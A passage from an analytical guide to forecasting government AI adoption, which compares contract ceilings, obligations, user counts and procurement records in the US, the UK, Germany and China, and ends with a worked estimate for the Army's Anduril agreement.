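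The Air Force may still have been buying more. C3 AI's total revenue would not show the increase if other customers cut back by more, and orders take time to follow a new ceiling. But if the Air Force had spread the extra $350 million evenly over four years (a period assumed for illustration), it would have added about $22 million a quarter, nearly a third of C3 AI's quarterly revenue. An increase of that size would be too small to notice in Palantir's accounts but is hard to miss in those of a small company, so a forecaster can check within a year or so whether the orders are arriving.

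### Where company accounts fall short

Private companies don't have to publish accounts, so there is no comparable figure for Anduril, which holds the $20 billion Army contract, or for OpenAI. Microsoft and Google's parent company are listed, but their government AI sales are a small part of their total revenue. Detailed figures therefore exist mainly for listed companies like Palantir that sell a lot to governments, and Palantir's growth is a poor estimate of the average supplier's.

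"Government" is also a broad category. Palantir's US figure combines the military with civilian customers such as the Federal Aviation Administration, and it includes hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, the Army agreed to buy eight TITAN systems, mobile ground stations for processing intelligence. The category may also leave out some military work. Palantir executives praised L3Harris, a defence contractor, among other customers on the quarter's earnings call, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Sales to such a company could count as commercial even if the software ends up supporting a weapons programme.

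Revenue depends on price as well as use. If the invented agency renewed its accounts at twice the price, the supplier's revenue would double with no new users. Palantir reported that its existing customers were spending 65% more than a year earlier, and higher prices, more users and extra products could each have contributed. Use can also grow faster than revenue. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told analysts that Maven now has more than 100,000 users, about five times the number officials gave in May 2025. The company's US government revenue only slightly more than doubled between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The two user counts may not be comparable, because the 2025 figure was for active users and Sankar didn't say how often someone has to use Maven to be counted.

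## Records of government use of AI

User counts like Maven's measure the use of AI directly, and the US government publishes a yearly inventory of AI systems in civilian agencies. Both capture a lot that contract data miss. But officials rarely define a "user", and the inventory leaves out the military, which accounts for most spending on AI contracts.

### The inventory of use cases

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into one inventory. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 "use cases" from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Each is one application of AI, such as software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

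Many of these systems are not in use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to include pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired systems. Three published figures together give a rough share for each stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 use cases, or 50%, as deployed or piloted. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts nearly 60% in the pilot or pre-deployment stage, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts about 9% in retirement. If all three cover the same entries, about 31% were in operation, 19% were pilots and 41% were in pre-deployment. These shares are approximate because the Brookings figure covers only entries that gave a stage, but they suggest that roughly 1,100 of the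 3,611 use cases were in operation.

Accounts of the inventory's growth also differ. GovExec reports a 105% increase from 1,757 use cases in 2024, while Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. The lower 2024 total may come from an early version of that year's inventory, before some agencies had finished reporting. Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the increase from the higher 2024 total is about 50%. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter said the overall rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase.

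The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department held about $90 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential value in Denford and colleagues' count of new AI contracts. The best-known tally of federal AI contracts and the main tally of federal AI uses therefore cover almost entirely different parts of the government, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful cost per use case.

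Even for civilian agencies, the lists depend on what each office chooses to report. GAO reviewed earlier inventories from 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and correct their data to comply with the rules. GAO left out the Defense Department, having recently published other reports on the department's AI work.

Still, the inventory shows how much AI use a search of contracts can miss. Among working systems whose builder was reported, agency staff built 28% without a contractor, but most entries don't say who did the work. Brookings also found use cases at 41 agencies, while Denford and colleagues found AI contracts at 28, one of which was the Defense Department. If both studies define an agency in the same way, at least 14 agencies reported using AI but had no AI contract that a keyword search could find. Some may be using AI features in software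 they already rented.

The number of use cases is a poor measure of how many people use AI, since a research tool for five scientists and a chatbot for a whole department could each be one entry. Some agencies now list chatbots in a separate inventory of commercial products. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. That is probably better evidence of how far AI has spread than the total of 3,611 use cases, but it covers employees with access to a chatbot, many of whom may not have used it.

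### Eight counts of the same users

GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's main chatbot platform for military personnel, civilian staff and contractors, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that within two months, five of the six branches had made it their preferred AI platform. Officials and one supplier have published very different user numbers for the platform in 2026.

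| Month | Users | What the figure counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 million | The whole workforce | OpenAI |
| February | Over 1 million | Everyone who had used it so far | The department |
| May | 1.3 million | Everyone who had used it so far | The department |
| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Emil Michael, chief technology officer |
| June | Over 1.6 million | Everyone who had used it so far | The department's AI office |
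| September | 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it so far | James Mazol, a senior research official |
| September | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | James Mazol |
| September | Over 2 million | Users in a single week | The department's top AI officer |

The largest figure, 3 million, is roughly the number of people who were allowed to use GenAI.mil, although OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million" people. At about the same time, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the number of unique users at just over one million.

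A count of everyone who has ever logged in would not fall even if half of the users stopped using the platform. The number of new users is more informative. GenAI.mil gained about 500,000 a month in its first two months and then about 100,000 a month until the end of August, when Fortune (2026) reported a total of 1.7 million. One would expect such a slowdown once the most willing staff had tried it.

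In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That conflicts with the number of prompts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May, or about 44 prompts per user. Over the roughly 110 working days since the launch, that is about half a million prompts a day. Even at one prompt each, 1.5 million daily users would have sent nearly three times that earlier average. Michael more likely meant the number of people who had ever used the platform, because CDAO put that number at 1.6 million two weeks later.

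Mazol gave his figures at a conference in September. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes him as saying that about half a million people "seem to be" using generative AI nearly every day. That is 17% of the department's 3 million personnel, compared with 57% who have tried it. The smaller share is much closer to state adoption, although "seem to be" suggests an estimate. If the estimate is right, activity must have increased a lot since the spring. At five prompts a day each (an invented rate), these people would send 2.5 million prompts a day, about five times the daily average up to May.

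The week of that conference, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a number that conflicts with Mazol's, since a week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol may have been quoting the August total, and ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, could have attracted many new users after they became available on the platform on August 31. But for both figures to be right, the platform would have needed at least 300,000 new users in about three weeks, and nearly everyone who had ever tried it would have had to return in the same week. The two officials were probably counting different things. A forecasting question about "GenAI.mil users" that doesn't define the term could resolve at 500,000 or 2 million.

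### Chatbots for a dollar or less

GSA's OneGov programme negotiates government-wide deals with software companies. In August 2025 it obtained three AI products for almost nothing. GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would cost each agency $1 for the first year. GSA (2025) announced a "nominal fee of $1" for Anthropic's Claude, and a separate release, GSA (2025), priced Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

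By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At a dollar or less per agency, 120 orders would cost at most $120. The total may be higher, because *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the Claude price as $1 per user, but a million users at that price would still cost only $1 million. Contract data for that year would therefore show almost no spending on these tools, even if they were changing office work substantially.

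The figure of 3.4 million people for "availability" counts everyone who has access, whether or not they use it. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users in federal, state and local government, but OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes more than one million government employees who "have access". The two statements probably refer to the same people, so OpenAI's "users" may include many who have never opened ChatGPT.

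GSA also reports savings, which are easy to mistake for spending. It credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and says they widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 per employee. GSA doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculated the savings. If it multiplied the discount by the number of employees with access, the total includes savings on accounts that nobody uses.

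The cheap offers began to run out in autumn 2026, and most of the new terms charge for use.

| Product | Earlier price | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage, with no licence fee or minimum, from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage, with no minimum |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Offer extended to February 28, 2027 |
| USAi, GSA's own AI platform | Free | A platform fee plus the cost of usage |

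*Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the Gemini deal has now been extended twice. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that the change to USAi came in September.

A change in price can look like a change in adoption. Suppose the invented agency's 400 weekly users had been using ChatGPT under the $1 offer, and each now uses $20 of computing a month at list price. With the 50% discount, the agency would pay $48,000 a year. Its spending would rise 48,000-fold even though the same 400 people were doing the same work.

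After that jump, spending should be a better guide to use than before, because under usage charges an account that nobody opens costs nothing. But spending is a poor guide to the number of users. Wilkinson quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. If 20 of the 400 began running AI agents that cost the agency $1,000 each per month, the annual bill would rise to about $286,000 with no new users.

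Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the real cost of the promotional prices comes later, once staff are used to a tool and the agency has less power to bargain or leave. If she is right, adoption began in the promotional year, and obligations will lag it by a year or more. Agencies can still leave, because the new ChatGPT and Claude terms commit them to no minimum.

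Some use may never involve a government purchase. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

### Models on classified networks

The May 2026 agreements to put commercial AI on the Defense Department's classified networks were a major step with no published price. The department's first release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department added Oracle a few hours later, so some articles mention seven companies and others eight. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight.

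*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) gives no value for the agreements. Counting them as zero in a spending total would be wrong, because agencies may pay for them through cloud contracts they already hold.

The agreements don't show that classified work depends on these models either. In late September, nearly five months after the announcement, Mazol was still saying the department was "going to" spread frontier models to secret and top secret networks. The agreements make classified use more likely within a year or two, but a user count for those networks would be much stronger evidence.

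### Accounts that nobody opens

The Army's headsets are still the clearest audited case of spending without use, with nearly 10,000 put into storage. Unused chatbot accounts are harder to find, because an agency can report that a system "reached" its whole staff even if many of them never used it. According to Mazol's figures, about 1.3 million of the Defense Department's 3 million people had not used GenAI.mil by September.

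The amount wasted on idle accounts depends on the contract. At ChatGPT's normal government licence fee of $15 per user per month, 1.3 million idle accounts would cost $234 million a year, all of which would count as AI spending. If the department paid only for usage, they would cost nothing. Mazol's figures alone are therefore evidence of limited uptake rather than waste.

GSA has hinted that few agencies took up some of its offers. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs its Office of IT Products, said in August that GSA was looking at "what may not have taken flight so much" as it prepared new deals, but she didn't name the products. About 9% of entries in the civilian inventory, or roughly 325, had been retired. Some of those systems probably failed, while others did their job or were replaced by something better, so the 9% isn't a failure rate.

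### Whether money or use comes first

The Defense Department signed the 2024 Maven contract before the software was in wide use. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract was meant to extend the software to thousands of people at five combatant commands. Use then grew quickly enough for officials to raise the contract's ceiling, and user numbers kept climbing afterwards.

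| Date | Money | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Contract with a $480 million ceiling | Thousands planned |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised to $1.275 billion | Over 20,000 active |
| September 2025 | $293 million obligated | Not published |
| January 2026 | Not published | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | Not published | Over 100,000 |

The last two user figures come from Mazol, who linked the growth to the war with Iran (quoted in Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The higher ceiling was in place at least seven months before that surge. This timing fits the view that a high ceiling mainly shows how fast an agency could expand in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether obligations rose before, during or after the number of users doubled. Palantir's US government revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so spending and use probably rose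 at around the same time, but that revenue covers all of the company's products. The war may have increased both, in which case neither caused the other.

In the Marine Corps, too, the number of Maven accounts could jump well before the number of Marines who use the software each week does. From October 1, 2026, everyone in the units the expansion covers can get an account, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Pentagon did not immediately say what the licences cost.

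GenAI.mil grew in the opposite order, with users coming before the large sums. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the launch, and over a million had tried the platform two months after it. Public records from October 2025 show only $2 million obligated to Google under its frontier AI award. The real cost may be much higher, because it isn't clear which agreement pays for Gemini on the platform. Still, contract data showed no sign of a 12-fold increase in users. The large sums came later, in a request for close to $30 billion for computing capacity in fiscal year 2027. Michael said the department needed that capacity to expand its uses of AI, but officials may have planned much of the request before the platform opened.

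These cases suggest that spending tends to come before use when people can't try a product until the agency has paid for it, and after use when the supplier gives it away at first. This is based on only two military systems, and the user numbers for both come from officials who want to show progress.

Civilian purchases of ChatGPT offer a better test, because usage charges began on a known date. Orders usually appear on USAspending within days, although many will go through resellers and cloud marketplaces under other names. If obligations are still tiny by spring 2027, even counting orders found through those intermediaries, many of the million government employees with access to ChatGPT probably weren't using it much.

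## Procurement figures outside the United States

Other governments' announced figures for AI purchases also range from firm commitments to hopes, but the names of the stages differ by country. In Britain and the EU, the nearest equivalent of a US contract vehicle is a framework agreement, which sets terms for later orders, known as call-offs. In Germany, parliament also votes on individual contracts. China's military publishes notices of some purchases but no running record of commitments like the US contract database.

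### Maximum values in British and EU notices

British public bodies publish tenders and awards on the government's Find a Tender site. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, officials must state a framework's estimated value. They base it on the most that buyers could expect to pay under all the contracts that might use the framework, so it is closer to a ceiling than to a forecast. Frameworks normally guarantee no orders, whereas a US IDIQ contract guarantees at least a small minimum.

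The EU's database, Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), shows the maximums set for framework agreements better than the orders placed under them, because EU rules don't require a notice for each order. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Danish case about tube-feeding equipment, that the notice for a framework must state a maximum quantity or value, and that the framework has no further effect once orders reach it. US officials could add $795 million to Maven's ceiling when they expected more demand. EU buyers have less room to raise a maximum later, so they have a reason to set a generous one at the start. The ruling applied the general procurement directive, so it may not cover purchases made under the separate defence directive.

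Some defence purchases appear in TED. In April 2026, for example, the German armed forces' procurement office published an award notice for radar spare parts, TED's *Ersatzteilfolgebedarf für Präzisionsanflugradar "PAR-80"* (2026). But EU governments can exempt a purchase from the tender rules to protect essential security interests, so a TED search that finds no AI weapons for a country is weak evidence that the country isn't buying any.

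### Palantir in Britain

On September 18, 2025, the British defence secretary, John Healey, signed a partnership with Palantir. The publicity combined money Palantir would invest in Britain with money it could receive from British defence work. ADS's *Strategic partnership to boost UK military AI and innovation* (2025), a defence trade body's copy of the announcement, puts the investment at up to £1.5 billion, with up to 350 jobs created. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* puts the defence work at up to £750 million over five years, the potential value of "opportunities" the partners would identify.

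| Sum | Who would pay | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £1.5 billion | Palantir | An investment pledge |
| Up to £750 million over five years | Ministry of Defence | Possible future purchases |
| £240.6 million over three years | Ministry of Defence | A contract awarded after the partnership |
| £75 million over three years | Ministry of Defence | The earlier agreement |

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, made it easier to confuse the company's investment with the government's spending. Newswav's *US firm's £1.5bn investment a major boost to UK defence sector* quotes him as saying that the partnership would see "up to £750 million invested" in defence technology, although this was money the UK defence ministry might spend. Ad Hoc News (2025) then described a single deal with the ministry worth up to £1.5 billion, made up of a £750 million contract and the company's own investment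 commitments. A forecaster who copied the £1.5 billion figure would have counted Palantir's spending as the government's.

Better-sourced reports also overstated the contract that followed. Poddar, in *Palantir deepens UK presence with new defence deal and AI investment*, cited Bloomberg's report that Palantir was about to finalise a £750 million, five-year contract before the end of the year. The contract in TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* is worth £240.6 million over three years. Because the terms differ, annual figures are a fairer comparison. The ministry will pay about £80 million a year if it uses the full value, compared with the £150 million a year implied by the reports. It paid £25 million a year under the earlier agreement, which ITPro's *MoD targets 'integrated' data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal* describes. Annual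 spending would therefore roughly triple, far less than the "tenfold" increase in some headlines.

The ministry could still reach £750 million through other contracts, and its announcement did not reserve the money for Palantir. In it, the ministry linked the partnership to the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network for finding and attacking targets, but also said the network would have many suppliers.

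The £240.6 million contract is fairly good evidence of regular use, because it pays for "continued licensing and support" of software that the ministry already had and that helps with live operational decisions. However, the ministry awarded it without competition under a defence and security exemption, and a buyer may renew because leaving would be difficult as well as because staff like the product. British departments also publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000, which can help show whether a contract leads to actual spending.

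### Germany's AI-guided strike drones

A loitering munition is a drone that flies to an area, circles above it and then dives into a target. On the models Germany is buying, software analyses sensor data and proposes targets to a human operator, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). On February 25, 2026, the budget committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, approved contracts for two models: the HX-2, from the AI company Helsing, and the Virtus, from the start-up Stark Defence.

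Headlines valued the programme at anything from €150 million to €9 billion. The ministry has to bring every contract above €25 million to the committee, and osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering "Kamikaze" Drones* seems to have reached the lower figure by mistaking that threshold for the price of each of the six projects approved that day. The higher figure, in TurDef's *Germany launches €9B strike drone shift led by startups*, is more than twice the combined maximum of the two frameworks.

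The main figures for the two contracts are these:

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| Framework maximum | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Limit set by the budget committee | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| First order approved | About €270 million | About €270 million |
| Drones in the first order | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| First order as a share of the maximum | 18% | 9% |
| Firm orders by mid-November 2026 | Munitions for qualification tests | Munitions for qualification tests |

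DroneXL (2026) took the maximums from a Financial Times report on the procurement documents. According to that report, it was "not clear" why Stark's maximum was nearly double Helsing's. Dividing the value of the first orders by the quantities in Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives about €63,000 for each HX-2 and €123,000 for each Virtus. At those prices, each maximum would buy roughly 23,000 drones, so officials probably set the same maximum quantity for both companies and multiplied it by different prices. If so, the gap is not a sign that the ministry prefers Stark. The unit prices are rough, since the first orders may also cover training and equipment, and prices could fall in larger batches.

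The committee's €1 billion limit is a more useful upper bound than either maximum. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the ministry needs a new vote to exceed it with either company. Defense News wrote that options could "add" €1 billion to each deal, which would allow about €1.27 billion per company. Großwald and Table.Media both describe a cap on the contracts, so a total of €1 billion per company seems more likely.

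Großwald also reports that the committee must approve each new call-off, even below the limit. This fits the committee's normal practice. For example, one Bundestag agenda has a separate item for a call-off of 115 mobile field kitchens from a framework for up to 400. The agenda distinguishes permission to buy from the purchase more clearly than most US contract announcements do. The underlying papers are restricted, so outsiders often rely on leaks and trade reporters for prices.

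A committee vote is not a contract either. *Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*, an older statement from the German defence ministry, describes the committee's decisions as the basis for drawing on budget money. In the drone case, the ministry has signed contracts but cannot yet buy everything in the first order. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) explains that parliament allows the ministry to buy drones for regular service only after they pass qualification. By November 19, firm orders covered only the munitions for the qualification tests. The sum legally committed was therefore probably well below the €270 million per company that news reports had called an initial order in February.

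The Virtus passed its live-warhead tests at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). These tests are one phase of qualification, and cancellation clauses let the government withdraw if the drones fail a later one.

STARK (2026) mentioned the condition when it signed, promising several thousand systems within two years of "successful qualification". Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) reports that the company was still quoting a framework of €2.9 billion in September. That figure can accurately describe the framework even though parliament allows barely a third of it.

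In April the committee approved a third framework, with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) gives a maximum of almost €2.4 billion and a first order of almost €300 million. The three maximums add up to about €6.7 billion and the three first orders to about €840 million, or 13% of that. The €6.7 billion total may also overstate demand because one company could receive large orders while another receives almost none. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the committee, told Defense News that having three suppliers would let lawmakers direct money to the best products.

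Repeated votes also give political objections more than one chance to succeed. Green politicians objected to the US investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, and the defence minister answered that the stake was below 10% and gave Thiel no access to the business. That answer was enough in February but may not be for every later vote.

The drones will go first to Germany's armoured brigade in Lithuania, which is due to be fully operational by the end of 2027. The number of drones that brigade has received and trained with will be more useful for forecasting adoption than any of the sums above. *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), Großwald's running ledger of approvals and contracts, can help a forecaster follow the steps before delivery.

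### What Chinese award notices contain

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish notices when they seek a supplier and when they choose one. Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used these notices to examine military AI.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020. About 21,000 announced contract awards, and 18,354 of those were public. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 broad terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and removed 180 irrelevant results by hand. That left 343 AI-related contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards. About a third of the 343 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles.

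Only 205 of these contracts had a published value. The average was $240,000 and the largest was $3 million, so together they came to about $49 million. Yet the best-known figure from the study is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CSET presents it as a minimum. The researchers derived it in three steps:

1. They took China's official defence budget of $209 billion.
2. They assumed that 41% of it, about $86 billion, went on equipment, as in 2017.
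3. They multiplied that by the 1.9% of contract notices that concerned AI.

The last step works only if AI contracts are as large, on average, as other equipment contracts. A shipyard order and a $240,000 software contract each count as one notice, so the method could overstate AI spending considerably. The study argues that the true figure is probably higher, because the most expensive AI projects are likely to be classified and much AI spending goes to research instead of equipment. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that the missing spending offsets any overstatement. The $1.6 billion, which the study calls a floor, is best treated as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

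The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The researchers classified notices with keywords and, separately, with a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. Their definition is broad and includes hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, as well as data collection and virtual reality.

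Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a value. These contracts totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is close to the 2020 figure. If the other 767 contracts were of average size, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. The largest AI programmes are almost certainly missing, because a Chinese counterpart to Maven, with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, would have stood out among contracts this small.

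The notices also leave out much of what happens after an award. According to the study, a company that does well on a public contract can win later work through invitation-only or other unpublished contracts. A successful product may therefore disappear from the public record just as the PLA starts buying more of it, as US prototypes can when they move from OTAs to standard contracts.

The study compared May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024 because its data lacked some contracts from early 2023. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, though the study gives it as 16%. The notices' total value rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the average notice was worth slightly less. The study concludes that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement, although it also cautions against definitive conclusions. One year of modest growth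 in unclassified notices is weak evidence of a significant expansion, especially when Chinese leaders are pressing the military to adopt AI and officials have reason to use the word "intelligent" in project titles.

The first study found 343 contracts in eight months, and the second found 1,249 in eight months of 2024. The increase doesn't show that purchases more than tripled, because the second study used a wider definition and a different collection of notices.

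The notices are more reliable as evidence of who supplies the PLA. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the military filled 11 of the top 15 places in the 2025 study. Among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, however, nearly three quarters were "nontraditional vendors", which won 764 contracts. In this study the term means a company that doesn't report state ownership, while the US label depends on past dealings with the Defense Department. A chart comparing the "nontraditional" share of military AI in the two countries would therefore compare different things.

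A third CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals, an earlier stage of procurement, from the same two years. They covered command, surveillance and targeting systems. The requests help predict what capabilities the PLA will seek, but they don't show that any supplier could meet them.

### Targets of Chinese state investment funds

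The largest Chinese technology figures usually come from government guidance funds, which combine public and private money to invest in industries the state favours. Luong, Arnold and Murphy, in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 of them in early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43% of the target.

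Only part of the 43% was government money. CSET's *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* explains that the state sponsor usually aims to provide 20% to 30% of a fund's target, with other investors supplying the rest. On that basis, the state planned to contribute between 2.2 trillion and 3.3 trillion yuan. A headline that counts a fund's full target as government money can therefore overstate the state's planned share by a factor of three to five, before any fundraising shortfall.

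The shortfall seems to have persisted. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) counted more than 1,800 funds by 2021, with an estimated target of $1.52 trillion, and found that they had raised significantly less. Some of the gap may exist because newer funds have had less time to find investors.

The 43% shouldn't be used to discount a Chinese AI budget. These funds invest in many industries, and they buy company stakes rather than products for government use. A fund could invest its whole target in AI start-ups even if no official used their software.

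### Which comparisons between countries hold up

The public sources differ mainly in the stage of a purchase that outsiders can see:

| Country | Public source | What the headline figure usually counts | Can outsiders see money committed? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SAM.gov and USAspending | Contract ceiling | Yes, for most unclassified contracts, after a delay | AI inside larger purchases |
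| United Kingdom | Find a Tender | Framework maximum or possible purchases | Partly, from contract values and payment lists | Orders under frameworks |
| EU | TED | Framework maximum | Partly, since call-offs often have no notice | Exempt defence purchases |
| Germany | Budget committee votes and agendas | Framework maximum | Rarely, because the papers are restricted | Conditions that delay orders |
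| China | PLA award notices and fund announcements | Estimated spending or fund targets | No, only the values in some award notices | Classified and unpublished contracts |

A ranking can reverse depending on which stage the figures come from. The combined maximum for Helsing and Stark is about $5.1 billion at the exchange rate Defense News used. That is more than 20 times the $225.9 million that the Pentagon's drone group, DAWG, received for fiscal year 2026, but less than a tenth of the $54.6 billion the Defense Department requested for the group for 2027. Neither ratio shows which country is further ahead, because the German maximum covers several years and DAWG is only one of many US offices that buy drones.

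The CSET claim that China's military spent about as much on AI as the US military also depends on mismatched categories. The study compared $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion of Chinese spending with $800 million to $1.3 billion of US spending on AI in 2020. But the Chinese contracts include autonomous vehicles, for which the study lists a separate US figure of $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion. Adding the two US figures gives $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which would probably put the United States ahead. This comparison is still uncertain because some of the US money may appear in both figures and prices are lower in China. The two countries also define AI and count spending differently, according to the study.

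Comparing the $535.5 million of Chinese awards with the Brookings total for US contracts would be even worse, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of the PLA's spending appears in published notices. A safer claim is that the PLA awarded at least a few hundred million dollars of broadly AI-related contracts over two years.

Comparisons are most reliable when they involve the same supplier and similar products. Palantir's British defence contract is worth about $110 million a year, while its revenue from the US government is running at about $3.8 billion a year. The first figure is the value of one ministry's contract and the second is revenue from the whole federal government, so the exact ratio of 35 isn't meaningful. But the gap is far too large for those differences to explain, so a forecaster can safely conclude that the US government spends many times more on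 Palantir than the British government does. The figures don't show whether American officers use the software more often than British ones.

Growth rates are safer to compare across countries than totals, provided each source kept the same definition and coverage throughout. The 2025 CSET study meets that condition for only two eight-month periods, and the Brookings count of US contracts is sensitive to changes in wording. The 12.5% rise in the Chinese data and the roughly sevenfold rise in the American data are therefore not evidence that the United States is adopting AI faster. Counts of equipment delivered are harder to find but easier to compare, because a drone delivered to a brigade means much the same thing in Lithuania as in the Pacific.

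## Turning a contract figure into a forecast: a worked example

A forecaster can combine the checks described so far into a procedure that starts with a headline sum and ends with a range of outcomes:

1. Choose the figure to forecast and the record that will settle it.
2. Add up what the government has obligated so far.
3. Project that pace to the deadline.
4. Compare the result with similar contracts at the same point in their terms.
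5. Separate new spending from purchases that moved over from older contracts.
6. Check the answer against budgets and the supplier's revenue.
7. State a median and a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time.

The Army's agreement with Anduril allows orders of up to $20 billion until March 2036. We want to forecast how much the government will obligate under it by the end of fiscal year 2028, on September 30, 2028. By then, 25.5% of the ten-year term will have passed.

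### Choosing the figure and the record

The figure to forecast is the sum of all obligations under the agreement, by any agency, minus deobligations. The official record is on SAM.gov under contract number W9128Z-26-D-A001.

Private copies of the record can be badly out of date. HigherGov's page for the Anduril agreement, last modified on March 13, 2026, shows $0, although its page for a May order shows $2.1 million obligated. The gap is larger for the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir. HigherGov's copy, last modified in August 2025, shows $13.8 million. The data vendor Federal Compass lists $414.1 million, from orders dated July to December 2025, in *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS*.

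Even that total is out of date, because Voidly lists a further $45.2 million order from February 2026 and increases of $17.6 million and $47.7 million to two of the older orders. These bring the Palantir total to about $525 million by late March 2026, 38 times the figure on the stale page.

### Orders so far

Two orders clearly belong to the Anduril agreement, an $87 million counter-drone order from March and a $4.8 million order from May. The Army had obligated $2.1 million of the May order. If it obligated all of the March order, obligations total about $89 million after nearly nine months. At that pace, they would reach about $300 million by the deadline.

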